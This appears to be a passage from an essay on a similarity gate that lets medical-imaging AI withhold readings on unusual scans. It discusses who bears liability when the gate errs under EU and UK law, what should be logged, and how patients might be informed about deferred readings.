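If a gate accepts a film it should have deferred and the model misses a tumour, several parties may share the blame. The manufacturer may have chosen a poor score, the hospital may have installed the software without checking it on local scans, and the clinician may have followed the model's answer without looking at the film. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product, so a badly designed gate could count as a defect, although the rules do not specify how well a gate has to work.

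Responsibility for a wrongly deferred case is even less clear. In such a case, the model would have found a tumour, but the gate withheld its answer, and the clinician missed the tumour or the patient came to harm while waiting. The clinician made the final decision without seeing the model's correct answer. The hospital decided how many staff would be available to read deferred films. The manufacturer can say that its product gave no wrong answer. It seems unfair to hold the clinician solely responsible, particularly if the system deferred silently and nobody knew the case needed attention.

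DSA would let the physician decide whether to use the device despite a flag. Coleman tells manufacturers that offering DSA would demonstrate a good-faith effort to reduce safety problems. But each flag also creates a record that someone could later use as evidence. The physician may look reckless for using the device despite a flag if its answer is wrong, or negligent for ignoring the device if its answer would have been right. Without tested thresholds, physicians have no good basis for making this decision.

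Better records would make these disputes easier to resolve. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the model's uncertainty, whether the system intervened, and whether the human agreed with the model and why. For a similarity gate, the hospital could store the score, the threshold, the withheld answer and the waiting time. None of the ethical or legal sources discussed here settles how to divide responsibility for a gate's mistakes.

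### What patients should be told

Vandersluis and Savulescu insist that developers must not exclude patients secretly. Explaining why patients are excluded respects their dignity, and without that explanation nobody can hold a developer to its promise to include them later. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites a similar argument that people need to know why a prediction was withheld as well as why one was made.

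The law does not clearly require this. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people have a right to information about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and to contest them. A deferred patient gets a human decision, so these rights would not normally apply. They might apply to an accepted patient if the clinician merely approves the model's output. The Act leaves the government to define what counts as meaningful involvement.

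British doctors must also tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. The lack of a software reading might be material if it means a long wait, but would matter much less if a radiologist reads the film at once. The judgment concerned the risks of childbirth and provides little guidance on software that gives no reading for some patients.

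It would often be enough to explain briefly to the patient that the software has not been tested on many images like theirs, so a doctor will read the image without it. The explanation should add that an unusual image is not a sign of disease, since a patient could easily take "outlier" to mean that something is wrong. If the software serves a whole group poorly, patients in that group should hear this before they choose where to go for a scan.

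A patient who hears that an image "passed a similarity check" may conclude that the model's answer is reliable, although the check does not establish that. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, high similarity scores made people trust a result more. A hospital that mentions the check should also give the model's error rate on accepted patients, if it has measured one.
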